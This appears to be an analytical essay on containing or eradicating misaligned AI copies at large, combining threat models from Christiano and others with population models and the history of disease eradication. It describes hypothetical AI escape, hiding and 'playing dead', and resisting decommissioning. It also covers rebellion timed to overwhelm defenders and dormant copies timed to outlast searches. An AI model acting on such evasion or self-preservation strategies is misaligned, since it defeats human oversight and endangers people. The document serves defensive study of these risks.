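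Selection explains why a misaligned AI might persist better than why it might take over. If defenders keep removing the copies they notice, the remaining copies are the ones they overlook. Those might do great damage and conceal it well, or they might use little computing power and harm nobody. Segerie himself mentions a simulation of evolution in which playing dead was a way to avoid elimination. Selection could favour takeover if takeover were achievable, but a copy that tries and fails draws attention to itself and probably leaves fewer descendants than one that stays quiet.

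Some agents might be able to spread without copying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model. Stealing the weights of a leading model is difficult, but these agents can reproduce by copying their text files. *Personality Self-Replicators* expects them to do the sort of harm that computer viruses do and to be about as hard to shut down, but does not consider them a likely threat to humanity's existence. In the discussion that followed, the author put the chance that they would cause serious harm in 2026 at less than 20%, excluding scams started by people.

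These agents are vulnerable because they rent their models. Only a few companies sell access to models good enough for long tasks, and those companies can refuse service. But a commenter pointed out that an agent able to switch between companies, or to fall back on a freely available model, would be much harder to cut off. Its text files could also pass from one model to another, so deleting any one model's weights would not end the lineage. The author was unsure how far evolution would help these agents, because many evolutionary lineages go extinct.

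Misaligned AI could do serious harm without taking over. One commenter on Segerie's post doubted that self-replicating AI would lead to a general loss of control in a world without widespread robotics, but thought it could be a disaster for the internet. Banking and encryption might fail, and people might stop trusting any machine that had been online and come to value old, disconnected computers. Containment would then mean holding the number of misaligned AIs steady after they had already ruined a large part of the economy.

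### Failures that happen together

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, is more concerned with misaligned systems that people have put in responsible positions than with fugitives like those discussed so far. Developers train AI by searching through enormous numbers of possible ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. Some of these may be influence-seeking, meaning that they tend to expand the AI's own influence. They would score well too, because doing good work is an effective way to gain influence. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy doesn't solve the problem, since seeming trustworthy then becomes the best way to gain influence.

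Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking behaviour in AI to an immune system. They work only while the suppressors understand something that the influence-seekers don't. Once AI systems can outthink people, other AI systems have to do the suppressing, and these may become influence-seeking too because developers train them in similar ways.

This can go on for a long time without a disaster. The influence-seekers earn money for their owners and give sensible advice, because they would lose their positions if they misbehaved. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or an automated police system might seize resources when officials try to decommission it.

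*What failure looks like* describes a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a major cyberattack, that causes a few automated systems to fail. The disruption puts other systems in situations that their training didn't cover, so they fail as well. Once society can no longer recover, influence-seeking systems have little reason to keep cooperating, because what they will control after the collapse now matters more. Carlsmith likewise suggests that a hidden misaligned system might stop behaving well once other systems had disrupted civilisation enough. In *What failure looks like*, the catastrophe leaves behind powerful influence-seekers that "we can probably not get rid of".

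Segerie's copies are hard to remove because nobody can find them all, while Christiano's influence-seekers are hard to remove because they are strong. A commenter on Christiano's essay stressed that the AI systems in his scenario control or create armies at a time when every army worth having is robotic. Evidence that a fugitive copy can stay hidden for years therefore gives little support to Christiano's scenario, and defeating every fugitive copy wouldn't rule it out.

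Whether the scenario threatens every kind of containment depends on how closely the failures are linked. If 100 contained misaligned systems each have an independent 1% chance of breaking free in any given month, about one breaks free each month, and the probability that thirty do so in the same month is effectively zero. If all 100 instead share a flaw that a shock triggers in 1% of months, the average is still one a month, but they all break free together, and the chance of this happening within ten years is about 70%. The defenders could easily see five years without an escape first and conclude that their controls were excellent.

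Christiano's argument is therefore a problem for containment whose weaknesses are correlated. Using models from several developers would help if the common weakness were a technical flaw, but less if the systems merely had the same incentives. Suppose the defenders can shut down twenty systems a week. If twenty rebel, each will probably be shut down within a week, but if a hundred rebel, each has an 80% chance of surviving that week. The best time for any of them to rebel is when the others do, even if they have different designs and never communicate, because the same defenders have to deal with all of them.

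Defenders can reduce this risk by relying less on the threat of shutdown and more on limits that hold even when a system tries to break them. A system with no access to weapons, money or spare computing power can't gain much by choosing the right moment to act. But people have to maintain those limits too, and a large enough shock could take away the staff, electricity or networks needed to do so.

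A shock would also help copies already at large by interrupting the search for them. If 40 copies double in number every month and the defenders stop searching for three months, there will be 320 when the search resumes. The defenders may well be able to deal with that many, but containment would be harder if the shock had also turned some of the search systems against their users.

Successful containment may also make people less prepared. Christiano points out that a society that is good at stopping small failures may never get the warning that a medium-sized one would provide. Carlsmith expects visible failures to prompt product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps bans on some kinds of automated system. Steady minor damage from a misaligned population might maintain support for such measures, whereas a few years of apparent elimination might persuade voters that the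 spending was no longer needed.

### Coexistence between unequal rivals

A forum essay inspired by evolutionary biology and game theory argues that rivals with conflicting aims rarely destroy or subjugate each other, and usually settle into mutualism (where both benefit), avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves roam near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find rodents more easily around the monkeys. Humans avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Criminal gangs and large companies often find it cheaper to look for new markets than to wipe out their competitors. The essay concludes that a misaligned AGI would most likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them.

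One objection is that these rivals coexist because they are comparably powerful, so neither could fight to the end without heavy losses. That may be true of gangs and companies, and the monkeys and wolves are fairly evenly matched, according to the essay. But humans vastly outmatch jellyfish, plankton and bees, which are also among the essay's examples. Bees survive alongside humans partly because they pollinate crops, while jellyfish and plankton seldom have anything people would fight them for. None of these species can plan to become strong enough to win later. The examples therefore show that the weaker side can survive, but only when it is useful, harmless or not worth the effort of eliminating.

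The essay also argues that greater capability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as destruction, so there is no reason to expect a very capable AI to choose destruction more often. This doesn't follow, because capability might reduce the difficulty of one option much more than the others. An AI that people are trying to delete also has a reason to fight them that it wouldn't have if they left it alone. Even indifference can harm the weaker party, as the essay admits when it discusses the rainforest species that humans have harmed unintentionally.

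When aligned actors have the upper hand, humans have to decide how to treat a weaker AI. Mutualism seems unlikely, since people could get the same services from aligned systems without the risk. Avoidance is easier to imagine. According to the essay, destroying an enemy tends to get harder as the job nears completion, because the survivors adapt and retaliate. Defenders who have reduced a population to forty copies might decide that it is easier to tolerate those forty than to find them. People tolerate jellyfish for much the same reason, but the surviving AIs, unlike jellyfish, could become more capable within ten years.

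### What a bargain would need

Humans could tolerate an AI without making any agreement with it, but a bargain could achieve more. For example, the AI could agree to stop stealing in return for a guarantee that it can keep running. Both sides would have to prefer this to continued conflict, and they might. If finding the last copies would cost $10 billion and the agreement would limit the damage to $1 billion, humans would gain from the agreement. The AI would gain too if it otherwise expected the defenders to delete it.

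Someone would also have to speak for the AI. Carlsmith thinks copies of a system might coordinate much better than groups of humans, in which case one copy could perhaps negotiate for the rest. But a lineage includes modified descendants, some of which may have different aims and see no reason to keep an ancestor's promise. The human side has a similar problem, because one government might sign the agreement while another kept hunting the copies or secretly used them.

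Checking compliance is even harder. The AI can bargain only because humans don't know where all its copies are. If it revealed them, humans could verify that it was keeping the agreement, but they could also delete every copy. If it kept some hidden, humans couldn't tell whether those copies were obeying the agreement or preparing to break it. The two sides might agree to monitor thefts or attacks instead, but that wouldn't reveal preparations that hadn't yet caused harm.

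There must also be a penalty for cheating. Humans with no known target for retaliation could still threaten to resume the search, but that threat isn't very convincing if they gave up the search because it was too expensive.

Even an agreement made in good faith could fail as the balance of power changed. If controls on chips gradually weaken the AI, humans will be able to destroy it more easily in five years and may be tempted to break the agreement. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to demand something now that humans can't take back, such as control of its own power supply. Humans would be foolish to grant that to a system they don't trust. If the AI is getting stronger instead, humans have the same reason to fear that it will break the agreement.

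An agreement that dealt with all these problems would look a lot like surrender. The AI would disclose every copy and accept the deletion of all but one, which would run in a monitored data centre with guaranteed computing power. To make the guarantee credible, several governments might each hold a veto over shutting it down. As long as they could still agree to shut it down, the remaining copy would no longer be at large, so the AI would have been eliminated through negotiation.

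An AI offered a protected place in a data centre in return for surrendering might refuse, especially if it thought it could stay hidden. If it accepted, other misaligned systems might learn that escaping and holding out earns them the same protection. Making the offer could still be worth it to end a conflict with one dangerous lineage, but if a new lineage escaped every few months, the defenders would have to keep making the same concession.

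## Models of persistence, removal and cost

Defenders could face forty copies of a misaligned AI or five thousand, depending mostly on how quickly the copies multiply and how quickly defenders remove them. A simple population model shows how these two rates combine. Its numbers are all illustrative, because nobody has measured the real values for misaligned AI that is at large.

### Growth against removal

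Let x be the number of copies running at large. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count an AI system as part of a population only if it is active and can help add new members. The same rule is useful here, so a stolen file of weights doesn't count toward x until it runs.

When there is plenty of free hardware, each copy produces b new copies a day. Hardware eventually runs short, so let K be the largest population that the computers within reach can support. With x copies running, the unused fraction of that capacity is 1 − x/K, and the population gains bx(1 − x/K) copies a day. Meanwhile the defenders remove a fraction d of the copies each day. The net change is therefore

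dx/dt = bx(1 − x/K) − dx

A copy lasts 1/d days on average before the defenders remove it. While copies are rare, each one produces about b/d new copies in that time. This is the reproduction number, R. If R is below 1, the population shrinks towards zero. If R is above 1, the population grows until crowding slows copying to the rate of removal. At that point b(1 − x/K) equals d, so the population settles at x = K(1 − d/b).

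Suppose K is 10,000 and b is 0.20, meaning that a copy produces a new one every five days on average.

| Daily removal rate (d) | R | Copies in the long run | Removals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 7,500 | 375 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 0.18 | 1.1 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25, with one new arrival a day | 0.8 | about 20 | about 5 |

The number of removals per day is a poor measure of progress. Raising the removal rate from 0.05 to 0.10 increases daily removals, and raising it further to 0.18 sharply reduces them, even though the population falls both times.

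Elimination can take a long time even after R falls below 1, especially if R stays close to 1. At a removal rate of 0.25, the population takes about 130 days to fall from 1,000 copies to one. In *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a review of disease elimination, Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues (2013) note that elimination takes twice as long when R is 0.75 as when it is 0.5, other things being equal.

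The table shows two kinds of containment that could look alike from outside. At a removal rate of 0.18, copies persist because removal is too weak. At 0.25 with one arrival a day, removal is strong enough to eliminate any group of copies, but theft, release or new training keeps supplying more. The population levels off at about 20 copies, where a net loss of 0.05 per copy a day balances the one daily arrival.

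If the population persists because removal is weak, the defenders can eliminate it by raising the removal rate by a little over a tenth. If it persists because new copies arrive steadily, raising the rate from 0.25 to 0.30 cuts the twenty copies to ten, and raising it to 0.45 cuts them to four, but no amount of removal gets the average to zero, so the defenders have to stop the arrivals. When arrivals are rare, containment comes close to elimination. Four single-copy escapes a year would leave an average of about 0.2 copies running, so on most days there would be none.

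Some of the new arrivals could be the aligned side's own systems. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguish an agent that starts misbehaving by itself from one that takes up another agent's misbehaviour. In their 20 test scenarios, agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks. When the researchers told them to continue unsafe work already in progress, the figure rose to 40–95%. They had generated that work artificially and didn't observe an outbreak spreading by itself, so the experiment can't supply a value for b. But it suggests that a misaligned population might grow by converting other systems as well as by copying itself, in which case K would include computers that the defenders run.

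Removal alone may not stop that kind of growth. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects how a self-spreading attack would move through a population of AI agents in which a cleaned agent can catch it again. Even with the most resistant model, an infected agent passed the attack to an average of two others in each cycle of interaction. Cleaning 5% of the infected agents each cycle left about 95% of the population infected, and cleaning half left 37% to 58% infected, depending on the model. Cleaning every agent that was infected at the start of a cycle would also fail, because those agents would already have infected twice as many others.

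Defenders in that position have to work faster than the cycle or make agents harder to infect. Klepac and colleagues give the rule that a vaccination campaign must protect a fraction 1 − 1/R of the population, with R measured before anyone is vaccinated. That is half the population if R is 2 and three quarters if it is 4. Securing computers against a misaligned AI would work similarly, as long as the AI couldn't find another way in.

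### Luck when copies are few

The equation treats the number of copies as continuous, so a population can fall to 0.3 copies and later grow back to thousands. Real copies come in whole numbers, and a population that reaches zero stays there unless new copies arrive from outside. *A unified prediction of computer virus spread in connected networks* therefore uses a differential equation to find the boundary between survival and extinction, and a second, probabilistic model to find the probability of extinction from a given starting point.

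For the small model, that probability is easy to work out. Let q be the chance that the line descending from a single copy dies out. The next thing to happen to the copy is either removal, with probability d/(b + d), or copying, with probability b/(b + d). After copying there are two lines, and both have to die out, which has probability q². So

q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]q²

When R exceeds 1, the chance of extinction is q = d/b starting from one copy and (d/b)ⁿ starting from n independent copies. At a removal rate of 0.18, that chance is 90% for a single escaped copy, 35% for ten and about 1.5% for forty. At 0.10, it is 50% for one copy and 0.1% for ten.

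A run of failed escapes is therefore weak evidence that defences are adequate. If nine single copies escaped at different times, all nine lines would die out about 39% of the time even though R was above 1 throughout. The formula applies to the early period, before crowding matters. Bad luck will practically never wipe out a population that has settled around 1,000 copies, but one that hovers around ten could easily hit zero within a year.

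Spreading is often very uneven. In simulated outbreaks among AI agents, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that 53% of 318 infected agents infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The small model gives nearly the same figures when all copies are identical and each produces one other on average. About half produce none, and the top fifth produce roughly 65% of the total, only because some happen to last longer. Uneven spreading alone is therefore not enough reason for defenders to look for a special class of dangerous spreaders.

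Plans for the final stage of removal also need to allow for chance. Russell and Cunniffe (2025), in *Optimal control prevents itself from eradicating stochastic disease epidemics*, simulated a plant disease that spread among four groups of trees, with a fixed budget for felling. A standard optimisation method, based on average behaviour, produced a plan with just enough felling to bring the expected number of infected trees to zero. When they ran the plan in simulations that included chance, the disease often survived and spread again. Recalculating the plan at every step helped, but the new plans still included too little felling.

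A cruder rule worked better, which was to fell all the infected trees in one group before moving to the next, and then spend any remaining budget on more felling than the averages required. The order of the groups made no obvious difference. The optimised plan did slightly better only when the budget was too small for eradication to be realistic.

The same problem would arise with the forty copies. If a sweep has a 95% chance of catching each one, two survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only about 13%. At a 99% detection rate, that chance is 67%. Defenders who want elimination should therefore expect to spend more than would seem efficient.

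### Populations that need numbers to grow

In the small model, copies do best when they are rare, since they have the most room. Crawley and Tanaka consider the opposite possibility, in which misaligned agents work together to break into computers and so do better in large groups. Their equation is

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Here N is the number of agents, and τ is how long one joint attempt takes. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), in which case it adds κ new agents for each existing one. Over the same period, the population loses a fraction μ of its members. It grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. Without cooperation, p wouldn't depend on N, and the equation would reduce to the small model with no ceiling.

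Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by a fixed proportion. In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to grow. Cooperation cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4% per doubling, but this is enough to create a threshold at about 463 agents. A smaller population declines and a larger one keeps growing, even though its individual agents are no more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

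Crawley and Tanaka conclude that safety tests on small groups of agents can't show that large groups are safe. Their model is more encouraging about elimination, because defenders wouldn't need to find every copy. They could push the population below the threshold and keep suppressing it while it collapsed.

The threshold is very sensitive to its inputs, however. If the defenders in the example raised the loss rate by a quarter, the threshold would rise from 463 agents to about 2,900. If the group of 16 succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would fall to about 240. Nobody could estimate the inputs well enough to rely on a particular figure, and Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory as a toy that doesn't show whether any existing population is near a threshold. They also assume that a larger population loses the same fraction of its members as a smaller one, though the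 larger one might well be easier to detect. There would be no threshold if a copy could pay its own costs without help.

### Networks and reservoirs

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted epidemic models to computer viruses. In the standard version, a machine catches a virus from an infected neighbour, its owner later cleans it, and it can then catch the virus again. If every machine can infect every other, this gives the same equation as the small model, with K as the number of machines.

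*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) compared such models with incidents in a large, stable sample of personal computers. Few of the known viruses had appeared in a real incident, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold (R less than 1). Those that did spread did so more slowly than the simple equation would suggest, which would make sense if people exchanged software mainly with others nearby. In *Computers and epidemiology*, Kephart, White and Chess (1993) concluded that the spread of viruses could be contained and that central reporting within an organisation worked well.

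But some viruses lingered at a very low level long after antivirus companies had released a cure. In the standard model, this happens only if R is just above 1, and it would be a strange coincidence if so many viruses had that value. In 2001, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani offered a different explanation in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. On a scale-free network, most machines have few connections, but a small number of hubs have a great many. Their simulations and calculations showed no epidemic threshold on a sufficiently large network of this type, which means a virus could persist however slowly it spread.

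The virus persists because a hub soon catches it again from one of its many neighbours and passes it to others. But it may remain extremely rare. Let λ be the rate at which the virus spreads along a connection divided by the rate at which owners clean their machines. If machines have six connections on average, the infected share is roughly 2e^(−1/(3λ)), which is about 7% when λ is 0.10 and 0.25% when λ is 0.05. On a network where every machine had exactly six connections, the virus would die out for either value of λ.

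The result has limits. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, epidemics behave in the ordinary way if the network has few enough extreme hubs. Alun Lloyd, who had worked on the same question, told eWeek that the result also relies on cleaned machines catching the virus again. That assumption is doubtful for an ordinary virus once owners have installed a permanent fix, but it may be more reasonable for an AI that can look for a new flaw after defenders close the old one.

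Hubs also help defenders, since protecting the best-connected machines can restore the threshold. For misaligned AI, the hubs would probably include large cloud companies and services that host models or agents. Governments can regulate these hubs, which are also easier to locate than a few thousand private computers.

Private computers and other places that defenders can't easily reach can act as reservoirs, from which copies keep spreading to accessible computers. Suppose that nearly all computers are accessible, and defenders remove 40% of the copies on them each day. Another hundred computers are hidden, and defenders remove only 5% of the copies there each day. With b still at 0.20, R is only 0.5 in the accessible group, and the average removal rate across all computers is close to 40%. But R is 4 in the hidden group, where the number of copies settles at 75. If each of these sends a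 copy to the accessible group every hundred days, about four copies will be running there at any time. Doubling the removal rate in the accessible group would reduce those four to about one, but would not reduce the 75 in the hidden group.

Whether eradication is possible depends on the least reachable group, not the average one. The economist Scott Barrett makes the same point about diseases in *Eradication versus control* (2004), where success depends on the locality with the least favourable conditions. Klepac and colleagues observe, however, that a poorly connected pocket of infection is less of a concern than a well-connected one. Similarly, a reservoir of misaligned AI that almost never sends out copies would prevent eradication but make little difference to containment.

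### The price of finishing

Even when defenders could remove the last copies, they may decide not to pay for it. Barrett treats eradication as an investment, in which society spends more now so that it can stop spending later. If control costs C a year, the remaining damage costs D a year and the discount rate is r, then controlling the problem forever costs (C + D)/r in today's money. Eradication is worthwhile if its one-off cost, E, is lower:

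E < (C + D)/r

The discount rate is how much less people value money for each year they have to wait for it. If control costs $6 million a year and the remaining damage costs another $4 million, elimination saves $10 million a year. At a discount rate of 4%, saving that amount every year forever is worth $250 million, because $250 million invested at 4% would pay $10 million a year. At 10%, it is worth $100 million. Officials who care mostly about the next budget are in effect using a high discount rate, so they will stop short of elimination more often. By the same arithmetic, Barrett estimates that smallpox eradication repaid its international funding about 450 times over.

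He concludes that if eradication is feasible, a very high level of control can never be the best policy, because defenders who already make nearly enough effort to eradicate a disease could make slightly more and then stop altogether. Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal Disease Eradication*, derive this from a dynamic model in which the best policy is either to vaccinate at a low rate or to eradicate the disease. In the small model, defenders who hold the removal rate at 0.18 make nine tenths of the effort needed to get R down to 1, year after year, and still face 1,000 copies.

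The conclusion depends on defenders being able to stop control efforts after elimination, but with misaligned AI they may have to keep monitoring. If monitoring costs V per year, elimination is worth (C + D − V)/r. In the example, a V of $7 million lowers this value from $250 million to $75 million. Permanent strong control could then be sensible, despite Barrett's result. His argument applies best to a single lineage when defenders can account for every copy, and is much weaker for misaligned AI as a class.

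Barrett notes that eradicating a disease may be worth the cost when it first emerges but not once it has become established, because a campaign then has to protect more people. A developer that has just lost control of a few copies of an AI is at that early stage. Six months later, after the copies have spread to several countries, the same benefit could cost many times as much.

The last copies are expensive to find partly because a search costs about the same whether or not it finds anything. If checking a computer costs $1, each discovery costs about $1,000 when one computer in a thousand has a copy, and about $1 million when one in a million does. False alarms add to the cost. If forty computers out of ten million have copies, a test that wrongly flags one clean computer in a thousand would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate them all to find the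 forty real copies.

The remaining copies are also likely to be harder to reach than most. Klepac and colleagues explain that in disease campaigns, the last infections tend to be in remote areas, war zones and communities that earlier efforts overlooked. The last copies of an AI would tend to be on computers whose owners refuse access or in countries that won't cooperate. Support for the search may also be fading by then.

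Defenders deciding whether to eliminate a misaligned AI should compare the total cost of elimination with the total cost of continued containment, because a high cost per copy removed can be a misleading reason to give up. *The economics of malaria control and elimination* cites a cost of about $18 million for each polio case averted near the end of that campaign, but also reports that eradication is expected to save tens of billions of dollars overall. *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis* projected that eradicating river blindness in Africa would raise the cost of each treatment to $3.90 in the final stage, compared with $0.90 under continued control. The total cost through 2045 would still be lower, at $2.7 billion instead of $4.3 billion.

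Defenders who stop early also risk losing what they have already paid for. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi, 2015) reviews studies of campaigns that require large sums up front, which can be wasted if the disease returns. The setback would be especially large in the small model, where the population grows much faster than the defenders can reduce it. If they reduced it to twenty copies and then stopped all removal, it would reach 5,000 in about a month. Getting from 5,000 back to a single copy at a removal rate of 0.25 would take about five months.

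Barrett describes cases in which each country would eliminate a disease from its territory if it knew that all the others would, so the countries need only reassurance. In harder cases, the last country would gain less from elimination than it would spend, even after every other country had finished. Suppose clearing the last reservoir costs its host country $20 million and saves it $5 million, but saves the rest of the world $200 million. The host would lose $15 million by acting alone, but the other countries could easily cover that loss. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett concludes that coordination won't always be enough and that eradication will generally require strong international institutions.

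It is easier to arrange for one country to pay another for eradication than for control, because eradication either succeeds completely or fails. Under ordinary control, each country's efforts reduce the risk to its neighbours, who can then do less themselves. With eradication, a rich country can see that a particular contribution would let it stop paying for defences. It would have less reason to pay if it had to keep monitoring for new lineages anyway. A government that wanted to use copies of the AI secretly might refuse any reasonable payment.

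### Risk that accumulates

The discussion so far has assumed that yearly damage under containment is small and steady. But containment can also fail and allow a resurgence, and even a small yearly risk accumulates. If the chance of resurgence is 1% a year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one within 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Within a century it is about 63%, and it approaches 100% over longer periods.

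Permanent containment would carry only a limited total risk if the yearly chance fell fast enough. If it starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total is about 18% over 50 years, and continuing forever adds less than one percentage point. The yearly chance has to keep falling, though, because if it levels off at 0.1%, each further century adds nearly a 10% chance. If it starts at 1% and doubles every decade, the total over 50 years is about 96%.

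Better detection, more secure computers and controls on new chips would reduce the risk over time, but it could rise if the copies become more capable or the defenders more complacent. An estimate of today's risk is therefore weak evidence of whether containment can last, unless it is combined with a view of how both sides will change.

The cost comparison should also include the possibility of resurgence. If a resurgence would cost $1 billion, a 1% yearly chance adds an expected cost of $10 million a year. In the earlier example, this would double the value of eradication from $250 million to $500 million, even if the copies had never caused more than minor damage. If resurgence could lead to permanent takeover, the loss may be too large for this method to give sensible results, and a policy that looks cheap on average could still be reckless.

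### An opponent that plans

The small model treats b and d as fixed, so it leaves out the opponent's ability to respond. A misaligned AI that expected a particular search could move before the search began. A method that removed 25% of copies a day in its first month might remove only 18% once the surviving copies had adjusted, which would bring R back above 1. A better estimate of d from the first month wouldn't help, because d would change afterward.

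Self-improvement could do the same by raising b. If copies found a more efficient way to run and that raised b from 0.20 to 0.28, a removal rate of 0.25 would no longer be enough. They might also raise K by learning to use hardware that was previously too weak. Defenders can adapt too, and aligned AI systems might find copies and close security flaws much faster than human staff could. The outcome would then depend on which side improved faster, which the equation can't predict.

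Waiting is even harder to represent, because x doesn't include stored copies that aren't running. Suppose five such copies remain, and each has a 1% chance of starting up in any month. There is about a 30% chance that none would start within two years, so two quiet years would be only modest evidence of elimination. This assumes the copies start at random. If someone has arranged for them to start only after the searches end, a quiet period during the searches would not be evidence that they are gone, however long it lasted.

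## The record of eradicating diseases and pests

Public health workers have often faced something like the problem of the last forty copies, working with real budgets and through periods without known cases that didn't always mean the disease was gone. Since the early twentieth century, governments and foundations have tried to eradicate at least seven human diseases: hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, smallpox, Guinea worm and polio. Only smallpox is gone, though veterinarians have also eradicated rinderpest, a cattle disease. The reasons the other six survived are more useful here than the success rate. Campaigners chose most of these diseases because they looked beatable, so two out of eight is not an estimate of the odds against AI.

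### Smallpox and rinderpest

When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its smallpox campaign in 1967, the disease was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected country. The virus kept circulating in crowded places anyway, so teams increasingly looked for individual cases and vaccinated the people around each one. This took far less vaccine, and it worked because smallpox causes an unmistakable rash and patients can usually name the people they have met. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after a campaign that cost all countries combined about $300 million.

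Eradicating the cattle disease rinderpest took two attempts. Between 1962 and 1976, African governments and foreign donors vaccinated cattle until only a few pockets of infection remained. Most governments then cut back, and in the early 1980s the virus spread from those pockets across much of the continent again. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, launched a global programme in 1994. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, but rinderpest was not declared eradicated until 2011, because countries first had to show that they were still searching for cases and finding none.

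### Polio and Guinea worm

The global polio campaign began in 1988 and aimed to eradicate the disease by 2000. It has cost more than $20 billion and eradicated two of the three wild strains. According to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026), the remaining strain had caused 48 cases worldwide in 2026 by late October, compared with 52 in all of 2025. Pakistan's cases fell from 31 to six, while Afghanistan's rose from 21 to 42.

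Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials blame the cases on refugees returning from Pakistan. Returning families may well have carried the virus, but they are unlikely to be the only cause, because Pakistan's own cases were falling steeply at the time. In September 2024 the Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination, so parents now have to take their children to mosques or other sites. The eradication campaign has a good vaccine and almost forty years of experience, but it still can't finish while one government stops vaccinators from going door to door. A search for copies of a misaligned AI could also stall if one government restricted it.

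Guinea worm is a parasite that people catch from drinking water. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin. No vaccine or medicine exists, so the eradication campaign relies on filtering drinking water through cloth, treating ponds, and keeping infected people and dogs out of the water. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) gives a provisional count of ten human cases in 2025, down from about 3.5 million a year in 1986. The Center itself has put $500 million into the effort, according to CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate*.

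The number of cases has been close to ten since at least 2022. WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* lists 13 that year, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. It hasn't reached zero mainly because the same worm infects animals, mostly dogs. Countries reported nearly 700 infected animals in 2025, about two thirds of them in Cameroon. WHO had certified Cameroon free of the disease in 2007, before the worm returned from neighbouring Chad.

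The search for Guinea worm now finds very few infections for its size. National programmes investigated more than a million rumours in 2025, about 1,400 for every infected person or animal. In Ethiopia, field staff inspected 502 dead wild animals in ten months and found one worm, in a baboon (The Carter Center, 2025). WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication* (2026) acknowledges that eradication has been more complex than anyone expected and that the target "still feels some distance away".

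### Malaria, measles and the two coronaviruses

WHO's global malaria programme, which ran from 1955 to 1969, depended on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT and treating patients with chloroquine. Malaria disappeared from most of Europe and from several countries elsewhere, but the programme largely left out tropical Africa, where the disease was worst. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, parasites became resistant to chloroquine, and donors tired of funding a programme that had run past its expected end. Sri Lanka had only 17 cases in 1963 and stopped most of its spraying. By the end of the decade it had suffered an epidemic of more than half a million cases. It tried again later, and WHO certified it malaria-free in 2016.

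Measles has returned to the Americas even though it has an excellent vaccine and no animal host. The region eliminated it in 2016, lost that status after outbreaks in Venezuela and Brazil, regained it in 2024, and lost it again in November 2025 because of sustained spread in Canada. On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) also withdrew the status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports 5,412 confirmed US cases in the year to 12 November, and 58,213 across the Americas, about 4.5 times as many as a year earlier.

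A small lapse in vaccination was enough to let measles spread again. In a population without immunity, one measles patient infects about 12 to 18 others, so 92% to 94% of people need protection to stop the spread (1 − 1/R, where R is the number each patient infects). Vaccination among American kindergarten children fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26. The average understates the problem, because unvaccinated people tend to live near one another. PAHO (2025) found that 89% of that year's cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown.

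Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) explains that under PAHO's test, a country loses that status only after the same lineage of the virus has circulated without interruption for at least 12 months. A country can therefore have repeated imported outbreaks and keep its status. An agency that applied this rule to misaligned AI could announce elimination every year while new lineages kept escaping.

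SARS, a coronavirus disease that appeared in China in late 2002, infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. Health authorities stopped it by July 2003 without a vaccine, by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. The same measures slowed COVID-19 but didn't stop it, and it is now endemic. The outcomes differed in large part because people with COVID-19 often infected others before becoming ill, whereas people with SARS mostly did so afterward.

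*Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, a 2004 paper by the epidemiologists Fraser, Riley and colleagues, gives the general condition for stopping an outbreak by isolating patients. Let R be the average number of people each patient infects without isolation, and θ the share of transmission that happens before symptoms. If doctors isolate everyone perfectly at the first symptom, each patient still infects θR others on average, so isolation alone works only when θ is less than 1/R. If R is 3, an outbreak with a θ of 10% dies out because each patient infects only 0.3 others, while one with a θ of 40% grows because each infects 1.2.

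### Conditions for success, applied to AI

| | Visible infections | Other hosts | Lasting protection | Adaptation to countermeasures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Nearly all | None | Yes | Very slow | Eradicated |
| Rinderpest | Most | Wildlife, but not for long without cattle | Yes | Very slow | Eradicated |
| Polio | About 1 in 200 paralysed | None | Yes | Slow | Near zero for years |
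| Guinea worm | Yes, after a year | Dogs and other animals | None | Slow | Near zero for years |
| Measles | Nearly all | None | Yes | Very slow | Eliminated in some regions, then returned |
| Malaria | Many carriers have no symptoms | Few | No | Fast | Campaign fell short |
| SARS | Nearly all, before most spread | Animal source | None | Little time to adapt | Stopped |
| COVID-19 | Often only after spread | Several animals | Fades | Fast | Endemic |
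| AI at large | Only copies that do noticeable harm | Stored files | Partial | Probably fast | No contest yet |

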